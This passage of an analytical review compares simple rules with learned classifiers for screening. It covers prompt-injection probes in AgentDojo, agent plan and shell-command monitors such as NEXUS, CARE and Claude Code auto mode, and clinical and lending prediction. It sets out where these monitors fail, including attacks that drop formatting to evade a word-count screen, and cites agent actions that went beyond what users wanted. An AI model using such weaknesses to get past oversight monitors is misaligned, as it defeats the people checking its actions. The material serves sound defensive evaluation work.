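The "security analyst" wording has the highest balanced accuracy (BA), but Fomin considers it unusable. It flagged 41% of the texts in one set of ordinary requests and 91% of the harmless emails in another. If one text in 100 were an attack, this wording would raise about 62 more false alarms than the probe for each extra attack it caught. At that prevalence, one miss lowers BA as much as 99 false alarms do, so the analyst wording scores higher than the probe. A company that pays for a second check on every flag might well prefer the probe.

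Anyone comparing a checklist with a judge can therefore get almost any result by choosing the wording. The judge here is also a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

### Harmless near-copies of attacks

Kale and Vishwanath looked for the shortcuts that probes learn. They used AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent does banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel booking for a user. Some of the material the agent reads contains injected instructions. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open language models.

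In the usual test, a probe has to separate moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. Probes did this almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a regression on seven simple measurements, such as the message count so far and the length of the latest text, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using the content. The injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer.

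The researchers then built harmless versions of each attack:

- A clean twin is the same moment in the same task, without the injection.
- A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the malicious request with a harmless notice, such as a change to a meeting time.
- A harmless instruction is an ordinary sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A probe trained the usual way flagged 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions. It also flagged nearly all the attacks that had fooled the agent. Its balanced accuracy on just those attacks and the clean twins was about 0.60.

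To fix this, the researchers added clean runs and look-alikes, labelled as safe, to the training data, along with attacks written without the usual formatting. This resembles Corll's pairing of attacks with harmless texts. Retraining cut the share of clean twins flagged to 17% and raised BA to about 0.91. Clean twins mainly stopped the probe from relying on position in the conversation, and look-alikes stopped it from relying on formatting. The look-alikes only partly worked, since the retrained probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices put into attack formats for which the training data had no harmless examples.

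Kale and Vishwanath also trained a word-count filter, the closest thing in their study to a simple comparator. It uses only the latest text and none of the model's activations. The table gives medians over the six models. The last two columns cover attacks that fooled the agent, with the threshold set to flag 1% of normal texts. Those texts come from the applications used in training for one column and from the application under test for the other.

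| Detector | Clean twins flagged, % | Look-alikes flagged, % | Attacks caught, training threshold, % | Attacks caught, local threshold, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | | | |
| Usual probe | 80 | 98 | 79 | 86 |
| Retrained probe | 17 | 11 | 95 | 94 |
| Word counts, same new data | 8 | 4 | 100 | 96 |
| **New applications** | | | | |
| Usual probe | 70 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
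| Retrained probe | 6 | 10 | 82 | 74 |
| Word counts, same new data | 0 | 0 | 38 | 87 |

In familiar applications, the word counts match or beat the retrained probe in every column. This may be partly because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's bank account or email address within an application, so a word counter can learn that string. In new applications, the filter catches 38% of the attacks with the old threshold and 87% with one set on local traffic. Setting a local threshold requires normal texts from the new application but no examples of attacks, so this would often be an easy fix.

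The probe still catches more plain-text attacks than the word counts do. At the default threshold, the probe flagged 96% of these attacks in familiar applications, and the word counts flagged 85%. In new applications, the probe flagged 58% and the word counts flagged none. An attacker who knew that the screen counted words could exploit this weakness by leaving out the formatting.

Retraining the probe can also make it miss more attacks. With a local threshold in new applications, the usual probe caught 87% of the attacks and the retrained one 74%. The local threshold is strict enough that most clean twins already don't trigger an alarm, so the new data has less to fix. The case for retraining is strongest at the default threshold. If 1% of the texts in familiar applications contained attacks, the usual probe at that threshold would send about 315,000 of every million texts to a second check,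 and the retrained one 74,000.

### Word counts in Polish content moderation

Screening for harmful content also raises the question of how much a language model adds to word counts. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fine-tuned a Polish language model with 124 million parameters to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and compared it with a word-count baseline. The report comes from Billennium, which built the model.

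The main measure is F1 averaged over the five categories, which can't be converted to BA. On held-out texts like those used in training, the fine-tuned model scored 0.911 and word counts reportedly scored 0.868. On a separate set of 520 adversarial prompts, the scores were 0.496 and reportedly 0.462. If those baseline figures are right, both methods scored about 0.41 lower on the adversarial prompts, a drop roughly ten times the difference between them. The fine-tuned model's lead of 0.034 on these prompts is very uncertain, because only four of them are vulgar and only 18 are sexual, yet each category counts for a fifth of the average.

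Nearly all of the adversarial prompts, 505 of 520, involve crime. Górski and colleagues point out that a program that labels every text as crime and nothing else gets an F1 of 0.910 when all the decisions are pooled. Their model gets 0.929, and an established Polish rival, Sójka, gets 0.903.

The same imbalance affects the choice of threshold. When the team tuned the model's thresholds on these prompts, its average F1 on them rose to 0.70, but it then flagged every safe text as crime. The 0.496 score comes from thresholds tuned on a more balanced set, where the model flagged 5.5% of safe texts.

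The team also checked the training data for copies of test texts. They found 899 of the 900 texts from one public benchmark and excluded that benchmark. On the remaining benchmarks, the ranking depended on the task. In a cyberbullying test, their model scored an F1 of 0.669, against 0.459 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, another detector of the same size. On a set of harmful and harmless prompts translated into Polish, HerBERT-PL-Guard scored higher, 0.816 against 0.562, and raised about a fifth as many false alarms.

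## Fixed rules combined with a learned risk score for AI agents that use tools

To stop an AI agent from doing harm, a developer can screen incoming text and also check each action, such as a payment, a file deletion or a request for data, before the agent carries it out. Many systems check actions with both fixed rules and a learned model. For these systems, the useful measure is the add-on difference in balanced accuracy (BA).

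### Nine rules, a risk score and four responses

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a company's customer records. The agent plans to read the customer table, send a copy to an outside address and delete the old entries. A fixed rule might flag any plan that deletes data without permission. A learned risk score combines features of the whole plan, such as the number of steps and whether any step deletes data.

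*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's plans using both fixed rules and a learned risk score. The nine rules cover missing permissions, irreversible actions, sensitive data, network access, budget limits, suspicious patterns, insecure settings, operations on many files at once, and privileged actions prompted by untrusted material. Each violation is rated low, medium, high or critical. A separate inspector looks for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses in the plan's details, and its findings also count as violations. The risk score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of the plan, adjusted so that a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that the plan is unsafe.

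NEXUS works down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. Two or more critical violations: block the plan.
2. One critical violation and a risk score of at least 0.75: block.
3. One critical violation and a lower score: ask the user to confirm.
4. A high-severity violation: ask the user to confirm.
5. A medium-severity violation: send the plan back for revision.
6. A risk score of at least 0.70: ask the user to confirm.
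7. Otherwise: allow.

If the customer-records plan has one critical violation and a risk score of 0.6, NEXUS asks the user to confirm it. With the same violation and a score of 0.8, NEXUS blocks the plan. Hossain and colleagues count any response except "allow" as a catch when they measure how many unsafe plans NEXUS catches, so the score can add a catch only at line 6.

### Removing one part at a time

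Hossain and colleagues ran the main test, which has 128 plans, 103 of them unsafe, with every combination of the three parts. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from their published rates.

| Parts in use | Unsafe plans caught, % | Safe plans flagged, % | BA | Correct response, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 94.2 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 36.7 |
| Risk score | 37.9 | 0 | 0.69 | 19.5 |
| Inspector | 25.2 | 0 | 0.63 | 39.8 |
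| Rules and score | 94.2 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 64.1 |
| Rules and inspector | 94.2 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 36.7 |
| Score and inspector | 56.3 | 0 | 0.78 | 39.8 |
| All three | 94.2 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 64.1 |

Adding the learned risk score to the fixed rules did not change balanced accuracy. At every score threshold reported, the combination caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans (0.942), and rule violations alone were enough to flag all 97. The other six were missed even at the lowest threshold, 0.10, so their risk scores must have been below that.

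The results by category imply that all six were escalations spread over several steps. To catch more of these, the team added four running records, such as which sensitive data the agent had already seen. On 120 separate sessions that the team wrote, these records raised the number of unsafe sessions caught from 0 to all 95 without a further learned component, and caused no false alarms on the 25 safe ones.

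The results by category also conflict with the first row of the table. They imply that the rules alone caught only 78 unsafe plans, mostly because the rules missed passwords and sensitive paths. If so, the inspector raises BA by about 0.09. The learned score still adds nothing to the rules and inspector combined.

Used alone with a cut-off of 0.70, the learned score has an F1 of 0.549. The published F1 for the rules is 0.949, although their counts give 0.965. This comparison understates the learned approach because 0.70 is a strict cut-off. In the appendix, the same nine-feature regression catches 97 unsafe plans with one false alarm, the same result as the rules, presumably at a lower cut-off.

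The appendix also tests stronger models that use the inspector's findings as extra inputs. A regression, a random forest and boosted trees each caught 97 unsafe plans with no false alarms, for a BA of 0.97. They beat NEXUS by 0.02 because it wrongly flagged one safe plan. A small neural network reached an F1 of 0.892, but flagging every plan would give the same figures. On this test, either the rules or a well-tuned learned model would have been enough to catch nearly all the unsafe plans.

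### Blocking a plan or asking the user

The score does help choose the response. It raises the number of correct responses from 47 to 82 out of 128 by turning 35 confirmation requests into blocks.

A confirmation request stops an unsafe plan only if the user says no. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and each received one clearly dangerous permission request. Only 13.6% rejected it. If NEXUS's users rejected unsafe plans at the same rate, about 30 of those 35 unsafe plans would go ahead without the score. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so real users might be more careful.

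A fixed rule might work as well as the learned score. Without the score, NEXUS asks for confirmation whenever it finds just one critical violation. A rule that blocked all such plans instead would make the same 35 corrections, and perhaps some mistakes, but Hossain and colleagues don't test this. Even with the score, NEXUS responds wrongly to 39 of the unsafe plans it catches.

### Test plans that resemble the rules

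Nearly all of the plans come from nine templates that Hossain and colleagues wrote. The unsafe categories include destructive actions, privilege misuse, access to sensitive data, external communication and budget abuse, which closely match five of the rules. The templates also include markers such as "irreversible" and "sensitive", which both the rules and the regression use. The team doesn't say whether it wrote the templates or the rules first, but it added three of the nine rules during development.

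With this much overlap, the rules were almost certain to do well, which left the score little to add. The zero difference from adding the score is therefore weak evidence about the value of a learned score on real plans. Hossain and colleagues themselves treat results on their templates as upper bounds.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that testing rules on planted faults can be misleading. Its eight rules caught every planted fault of four types but none of two other types. The researchers then wrote another rule for one of the missed types. It caught all 50 of those faults with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the checker had passed.

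NEXUS's results on other teams' data are mixed. On 564 records from the R-Judge benchmark, F1 rose from 0.849 with rules alone to 0.861 with the full system, but Hossain and colleagues attribute that gain to a new rule about permanent access. Refitting the score to R-Judge records raised F1 from 0.848 to 0.892, which suggests a score trained on the right kind of data can help.

On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful and harmless tasks that often use the same tools, the full NEXUS system had the same F1 as its rules alone. The full system's balanced accuracy was about 0.51, roughly chance. The signs of harm in these tasks are mainly in the user's request, which NEXUS doesn't read.

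The team also wrote 200 plans without matching them to the rules' vocabulary. NEXUS reached an F1 of 0.881 on these plans. Flagging all 200 as unsafe would have scored 0.904, because 165 of them were unsafe. GPT-4o, a general language model, scored 0.956. There is no result for the rules alone on these plans, so we can't tell what the learned score adds here.

### Fixed gates added to a language model

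One can also start with a learned model and add rules to it. The roles in the add-on difference are then reversed:

Add-on difference = BA(model and rules together) − BA(model alone)

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that approves, denies or conditionally approves employees' requests for company data. Ten fixed gates force a denial, for example when a request has no stated purpose.

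| Correct decision | Cases | Model right | Model and gates right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deny | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Conditional approval | 5 | 4 | 4 |

BA is the share of correct decisions in each of the three groups, averaged across the groups. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score one third on average. The model alone scores (1 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.733, and the gates raise this to (1 + 1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.933.

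The gain of 0.20 comes entirely from three decisions that changed from conditional approval to denial. Balanced accuracy averages over three groups, and each of these decisions is one of five cases in its group, so each changes the score by 1/15, or 0.067. If the gates had changed only two of them, the gain would have been 0.133. If changes in either direction were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

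The result also depends on how one counts conditional approvals. If only a denial counts as a flag, the gates raise two-way BA from 0.70 to 1.00. If a conditional approval also counts, much as a confirmation request does in NEXUS, BA is 0.95 with or without the gates. Al Mandalawi and colleagues report that false approvals fell from three in five to none, but in their own counts the model never gave outright approval to a request it should have denied.

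The three corrected cases were a vague request with no stated purpose, profit figures for someone without clearance, and data sharing without an agreement. Each matches one of the gates. Al Mandalawi and colleagues don't say whether they wrote the gates before seeing the model's mistakes, and they give no result for the gates alone. The gates can't replace the model because they can only deny requests. They also depend on the model to read each request and determine details such as whether it states a purpose.

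### Commands and actions from other sources

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a combined system on 549 shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer), 507 of them from public collections. Fixed rules score each command based on its structure, the type of operation, the files it touches and known dangerous patterns. The system allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high scores. It blocks some commands with scores in between and sends the rest to a language model acting as a judge. The version without the judge blocks all commands with scores in between.

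| Configuration | Dangerous commands caught, % | Safe commands flagged, % | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and judge | 75.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| Rules | 75.9 | 1.8 | 0.870 |
| Rules without command structure | 73.2 | 1.8 | 0.857 |
| Rules without known patterns | 60.9 | 0.3 | 0.803 |
| Rules without file paths | 52.7 | 1.5 | 0.756 |
| Rules without type of operation | 42.3 | 1.8 | 0.702 |
| Separate language-model judge | 67.3 | 11.3 | 0.780 |
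| List of 22 text patterns | 17.3 | 0 | 0.586 |

The judge raises balanced accuracy by 0.005 by clearing three harmless file-copying commands. It can't raise sensitivity, because it receives only commands that the rules would otherwise block. The system missed 53 dangerous commands, all of which scored too low to reach the judge.

The tests that remove one part at a time probably overstate how much some parts contribute. The score is a weighted sum, so removing a part lowers it for many commands. A threshold chosen for the full sum may then be too high, and Liu and colleagues don't mention choosing new thresholds for these tests.

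A language-model judge can add more to fixed rules if it can overrule their decisions to allow an action. In *AgentTrust* (2026), adding a judge to fixed rules cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% on 630 actions and left false alarms at 2.1%, so balanced accuracy rose by 0.026. On a separate set of attacks, most of which depended on intent, the rules were right 48.1% of the time, compared with about 84% to 85% for four language-model judges.

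Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 ordinary actions recorded from its coding agent during employees' work and 52 recorded actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review. A learned classifier checks the remaining actions, and a slower second stage re-examines any it flags. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%, so balanced accuracy fell by about 0.01. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent nearly 800 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it missed.

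Anthropic doesn't report how the classifier would perform without the fixed rules, so the test can't show what the rules add. Some rules that users write are too broad to be safe because they let the agent run any command or program. Auto mode ignores these rules so that the classifier still checks such commands.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rules can add to a model. Its researchers graded more than 2,000 recorded runs by agents built on five models. A language-model judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a combined system caught with fixed checks on the agents' actions, even though the judge had the full transcripts and the code for the checks. Giving it the system logs as well didn't help. The 27 include only violations the combined system caught, so any it missed are not counted.

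## How often simple rules match, and why

Simple methods tied with complex ones in the bail court, came close when police counted earlier calls, and lost clearly to eCART on hospital wards. Several researchers have compared simple and complex methods across many data sets, and the simple ones usually come close. But "simple" in these surveys can mean a single measurement, a short weighted score or a regression on every input, and few of them include a checklist.

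### One feature against a decision tree

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only one feature. His program splits a feature such as age into intervals, predicts the most common outcome in each interval, and keeps the feature whose rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. He compared these rules with C4, then a leading program for building decision trees, on 16 data sets. On each data set, he fitted both methods to a random two thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 such splits.

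The one-feature rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees. More than half of the total gap came from two data sets, on chess positions and soybean diseases, where the gaps were 31.6 and 16.5 points. On the other 14 data sets, the average gap was 3.1 points.

Whether 3.1 points is small depends on the data. In one set of 3,163 cases, 95.2% belong to the same class, so a rule that always predicts that class is 95.2% accurate. The one-feature rule reached 97.2% and the tree 99.1%, a gap of less than two points, but the one-feature rule makes three times as many mistakes. On two other data sets, few methods had beaten always predicting the most common class by more than two points, so a near-tie there is little evidence for either method.

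The match rate also changes with the definition of a match, as a count from Holte's published accuracies makes clear:

| Largest gap that counts as a match | Data sets where one feature matches the tree |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 of 16 |
| 2 points | 6 of 16 |
| 3 points | 9 of 16 |
| 5 points | 11 of 16 |

One could therefore quote either 19% or 69% as the matching rate from the same experiment. The rate would also change with a different simple method or performance measure, so no single rate means much.

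### Linear models and five-feature scores

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gave the simple side more to work with. He used linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal method of classification, which adds up all the inputs with fitted weights. He compared it with the best result he could find in the literature for each of ten randomly chosen data sets, and calculated how much of the possible improvement over a fixed guess it achieved:

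share of gain = (error of fixed guess − error of linear model) / (error of fixed guess − error of best method)

The linear model achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over the fixed guess. Even when this share is high, the linear model can make many more mistakes than the best method. On one data set, the fixed guess had an error rate of 76.0%, the linear model 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear model achieved 91% of the improvement but made almost six times as many mistakes as the best method. Hand acknowledges this, but replies that such a difference still affects few new cases and may disappear under real conditions.

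A rule can score well on his measure largely by beating a method that nobody would use. At the moderate-risk threshold in the Yale ward comparison, NEWS achieves 93% of eCART's gain in balanced accuracy (BA) over a fixed guess, which has a BA of 0.5, but it raises about twice as many false alarms.

Short weighted scores are closer to a checklist. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, an early version of the bail study, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) tested their select-regress-and-round method on 22 public data sets (21 in the later version). The data sets have 11 to 93 features, with an average of 38. The researchers left out problems such as image recognition, where a person couldn't plausibly learn to decide from the listed features.

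Scores that used at most five features, each worth −3 to 3 points, had a mean AUC of 87%, compared with 92% for random forests that used all the features. On average, the scores therefore ranked 13% of safe-unsafe pairs in the wrong order, about 60% more than the forests' 8%.

Rounding the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Leaving out most of the features doesn't seem to have reduced it much either, since logistic regression with every feature did about as well as the five-feature scores. The forests probably gained most of their lead from combinations of features and curved relationships, which a sum of points represents poorly. A more exhaustive search for the best points didn't help. An integer program that ran for up to six hours per model reached a mean accuracy of 86%, the same as Jung and colleagues' quick method.

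In *Elaboration on Two Points*, a comment on Hand's paper, Holte (2006) examined what a second feature adds by comparing one-level trees, which use a single feature, with two-level trees, which can apply a second test after the first. On 10 of 15 data sets, the second level did less for accuracy than the first, and on three of those 10 it lowered accuracy. On an eleventh, both levels lowered accuracy, the first by more. On the other four, the second level added more than the first. On the chess data, for example, the first level added 13.9 points and the second added 20.8.

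When a second feature adds more accuracy than the first, the two may matter in combination, or the problem may just need many inputs. One of the four data sets, labelled SP, is probably the one Hand calls Splice. A one-level tree classifies 63.2% of its cases correctly and a two-level tree 79.4%. Hand's linear model reaches 94.3% without any interactions between features, so the one-feature rule failed there mostly because it used only one feature.

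These surveys also share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Cleveland heart-disease records are in Hand's collection, in Jung and colleagues', and apparently in Holte's. They are also one of Zhang and colleagues' seven clinical tasks.

### Regression against machine learning in medicine

Medical reviewers have mostly compared logistic regression with machine learning. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) found no benefit from machine learning in 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, according to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

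The restriction to a low risk of bias matters. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, a 2024 review, rates comparisons on five points:

- unclear or biased validation
- different use of data-driven variable selection
- different handling of continuous measurements
- different sets of candidate inputs
- different treatment of rare outcomes

Three of its 12 studies had a high risk of bias, and in all three the two models used different inputs. A model with better inputs can perform better whatever its formula, as in the domestic-abuse data. Comparisons that give both models the same inputs test whether the formula matters. In practice, though, the choice is often between a short checklist and a composite that uses information the checklist lacks, and these comparisons don't test whether the checklist can match it.

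The evidence is also narrower than "no benefit" suggests. Christodoulou and colleagues pooled only AUCs, because studies seldom reported other measures. Of 71 studies, 56 didn't report whether the predicted risks were accurate, and only one reported clinical utility. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a 2022 review, calls the same evidence for machine learning's superiority inconclusive. It also cites a review of breast-cancer survival models that found negligible improvement from machine learning.

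*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviews models that predict when removing a clot won't help a stroke patient. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 with a much wider range (0.65 to 0.98). These averages don't come from comparisons on the same patients, and the reviewers describe machine learning as generally equal or better.

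The distinction between simple methods and machine learning is also unclear. Hu and colleagues count a logistic regression as machine learning if the data determine its settings or its choice of inputs. Another reviewer might classify the same model as simple.

A single feature can also work well as a check on language models. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) reports that answer length rivals elaborate detectors of false model output. Similarly, Kale and Vishwanath found that message counts and text length could separate attacked moments from others almost as well as a probe. Length may be a useful cue, or it may do well only because of how the test was built.

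### Equal weights and the flat region around the best ones

A checklist gives every item the same weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this usually isn't a serious handicap. He put all the inputs on a common scale, gave each a plus or minus sign according to whether it raised or lowered the predicted outcome, and added them up with equal weights. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. The random weights had the correct signs but arbitrary sizes, and the regression figures come from cross-validation.

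| What the methods predicted | People and inputs | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 students, 10 inputs | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 students, 3 inputs | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression in the two small student samples and worse in the larger patient sample. That fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs at least 15 to 20 observations per input before its weights outperform equal ones. The patient data had 78 observations per input, and the Illinois data had nine. The faculty-rating regression was fitted to half the sample, or about 18 students per input.

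Simple rules can match learned classifiers because a wide range of weights gives almost the same ranking, which Dawes calls a flat maximum. If X and Y are unrelated inputs on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Hand shows more generally that if no weight is negative, the equal-weight sum's correlation with any other weighted sum is at least the lowest row average in the table of correlations between the inputs. For five inputs with correlations of 0.9 with one another, that minimum is 0.92, so fitting the weights can hardly change the ranking.

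Similar rankings can lead to different decisions. Suppose two scores follow bell curves, have a correlation of 0.80 and each flag the riskiest 10% of cases. The second score then flags only about 56% of the cases the first flags. The two scores might be equally accurate overall, but the choice between them would change the decision for many individuals.

Dawes's argument also requires each input to shift the prediction in the same direction whatever the values of the others. A missed court date, for example, must always raise the risk. The police questionnaire doesn't fully meet this condition, since for several questions a yes lowered the estimated risk once a regression took the other answers into account. The argument also assumes that someone has chosen good inputs. Dawes thought people were good at choosing inputs and bad at combining them, but the officers who relied on the victim's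 fear and neglected the abuser's criminal record did both badly.

### How much accuracy a rough score loses

Jung and colleagues' theorem puts a number on the loss. It treats a short score as the full model's score plus random error. Suppose the full scores follow bell curves of equal width for the safe and unsafe cases, and let γ be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the full scores within each group. Then

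AUC′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √(1 + γ))

AUC refers to the full model and AUC′ to the short score. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula works because the AUC depends on the distance between the two group averages relative to the spread of the scores. Random error multiplies the spread by √(1 + γ) without moving the averages.

For a full model with an AUC of 0.80, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.842. If γ is 0.25, dividing by √1.25 gives 0.753, which corresponds to an AUC of Φ(0.753) = 0.774. The last column below converts each AUC to balanced accuracy, with the threshold halfway between the two averages.

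| Noise, γ | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Even when the error varies as much as the full scores do, the short score keeps most of its ability to rank cases. But it loses 0.06 in balanced accuracy, slightly more than the amount by which NEWS trails eCART at the high-risk threshold. The theorem therefore limits the loss for a given amount of noise, but the loss may not be negligible.

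On the 22 data sets, the five-feature scores had an average γ of 0.22. That would lower an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.90, but the scores' average AUC was 0.87, which would require a γ of about 0.56. The drop was probably larger because Jung and colleagues measured the noise relative to a regression, so their γ doesn't include what the forests gained from combinations of features.

The theorem describes rounding better than it describes missing information. If a checklist leaves out an input that is higher among unsafe cases, the omission lowers the scores of unsafe cases more than those of safe ones. This error isn't random, so the theorem's formula can understate the loss. An example is a domestic-abuse questionnaire that leaves out the number of earlier calls.

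### Wrong labels and small samples

Wrong labels can make two methods look alike. If 2% of cases are unsafe, and a random 5% of both the safe and the unsafe cases are mislabelled, then about 72% of the cases labelled unsafe are actually safe. A true difference of 0.05 in balanced accuracy shrinks to about 0.014 when measured with these labels, too small for most studies to distinguish from zero.

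Hand shows that labelling errors also distort the model itself, by pulling its estimated risks towards 50%. With 5% of each group mislabelled, a patient with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of 5.9%, and no patient appears to have a risk below 5%. A hospital that flagged every patient with an estimated risk above 5% would therefore flag nearly everyone. The errors also make real differences between cases harder to estimate, so Hand recommends simpler models when labels are unreliable.

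That advice applies to random errors. If the errors follow a pattern, a flexible model can learn the pattern and look better than it is. For example, police records predict future calls partly because some victims are more willing than others to call.

Small samples hurt flexible models more than simple ones. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many outcome events per candidate input as logistic regression. They list several other common features of clinical data that favour regression, including noisy measurements, few inputs, and roughly straight-line relationships. They also say that machine learning does well with large samples and data with many time points. eCARTv5 had both, which helps explain why it is an exception.

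### A bank's borrowers, and 15 domains under shift

Hand's example of distribution shift comes from a British bank that made 92,258 two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a decision tree and a linear model to 2,500 of the earliest borrowers, then tested both models on later ones. His measure gave good and bad borrowers equal total weight, so it ranked the methods by balanced accuracy.

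The tree was better than the linear model at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th borrower. That is roughly when the bank could first have used the tree, because a two-year loan takes two years to show whether the borrower repays. Changes among the borrowers during that wait had reduced the tree's advantage. Hand's explanation is that the linear model captures broad patterns, which tend to last, while the tree also captures finer ones that don't. The example involves only one bank and one kind of tree.

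*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) makes a much broader claim about when to use simple models. Lukas scores a domain from 0 to 5, adding up to one point each for unstable relationships, poor transfer between sites, too little data for the problem's complexity, unreliable labels and weak causal knowledge. He recommends simple models at scores of 3 or more and complex ones at 0 or 1. In a comparison of 15 domains, the recommendation matched the winning method in 13.

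The rule for picking winners favours simple models. Where Lukas expects a simple model to do better, it counts as the winner if its performance drops less than the complex model's between the training data and the shifted data, even if the complex model still scores higher on the shifted data. For deaths in intensive care, a neural network's lowest AUC over the three periods was 0.740 and a logistic regression's was 0.716, but the table lists the regression as the winner. The network's drop is measured from an AUC of 0.954 on what appear to be its own training patients, so part of the drop is ordinary overfitting. The regression also used length of stay, which is known only after the stay ends.

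Ten of the 15 domains score 3 or more, and Lukas credits the simple model with eight of them. On the performance figures alone, the simple model leads in six, the complex one leads in three, and they tie on COMPAS. But the score made the same prediction for all ten, so it can't distinguish the high-stakes problems where a checklist would match from those where it wouldn't.

The other five domains are protein structure, weather, image recognition, board games and machine translation. Lukas required a test on shifted data for inclusion, but concedes that these five lacked a strict test of this kind and serve as examples where complexity clearly works. Getting them right therefore adds little support. Lukas also calls the comparison exploratory.

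Some of the individual entries are doubtful too. For sepsis, Lukas compares an AUC of 0.74 for qSOFA with 0.63 for Epic's model, and describes Epic's model as deep learning. But Epic's first model was a penalised logistic regression, and in the North Carolina hospitals it had a higher balanced accuracy than qSOFA over the whole stay.

The loan analysis is stronger. On 668,651 later LendingClub loans, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.69 for a regression with eight inputs and 0.68 for a transformer, a type of neural network. But one of the eight inputs is the interest rate, which a lender normally bases on its own estimate of the risk, so the regression may indirectly use the output of a more complex model.

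Lukas also predicts that by 2029, black-box foundation models (large models trained on broad data) will often fail to beat established clinical scores by at least 0.05 in AUC when tested prospectively at several hospitals. eCARTv5 has already beaten NEWS by 0.061 in such a test, but it consists of boosted trees and isn't a foundation model.

### Sorting the cases

The explanations above suggest that a complex classifier should outperform a simple rule when it has many informative inputs, combinations of inputs matter, labels are good, circumstances are stable and the sample is large. The table applies these conditions to the earlier cases. "Little sign" means tree-based models did no better than a regression or a short score on similar inputs.

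| Case | Informative inputs | Combinations matter | Labels | Shift in the test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of kidney patients | Unclear | Probably | Good | None | 1,722 patients | Boosted trees lead by 0.085 |
| Deaths in intensive care | More than eight | Little sign | Good | None | 21,139 patients | Regression leads by 0.042 |
| Hospital readmission | Many weak ones | Little sign | Fair | None | 9,766 patients | Near-tie |
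| Bail, two items against 64 | Two dominate | Little sign | Good, but some missing | None | 165,000 cases | Tie |
| COMPAS against two features | Two dominate | Little sign | Arrests only | For COMPAS only | 7,214 defendants | Tie |
| NEWS against eCARTv5 | Dozens, with trends | Probably | Partly doctors' decisions | New hospitals | 901,491 admissions | eCARTv5 wins |
| Call count against police records | A few dominate | Little sign | Reported violence only | None | 165,064 calls | Regression slightly ahead |
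| Prompt patterns against Corll's detector | Thousands of text fragments | Not tested | Fairly good | Little | 5,000 examples | Detector leads by at least 0.35 |
| NEXUS rules against its learned score | Few, mostly in the rules | Little sign | Good, but artificial | None | 128 test plans | Score adds nothing |

Several of these entries are rough judgements, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows the results. With nine cases and five conditions, a pattern could easily appear by chance.

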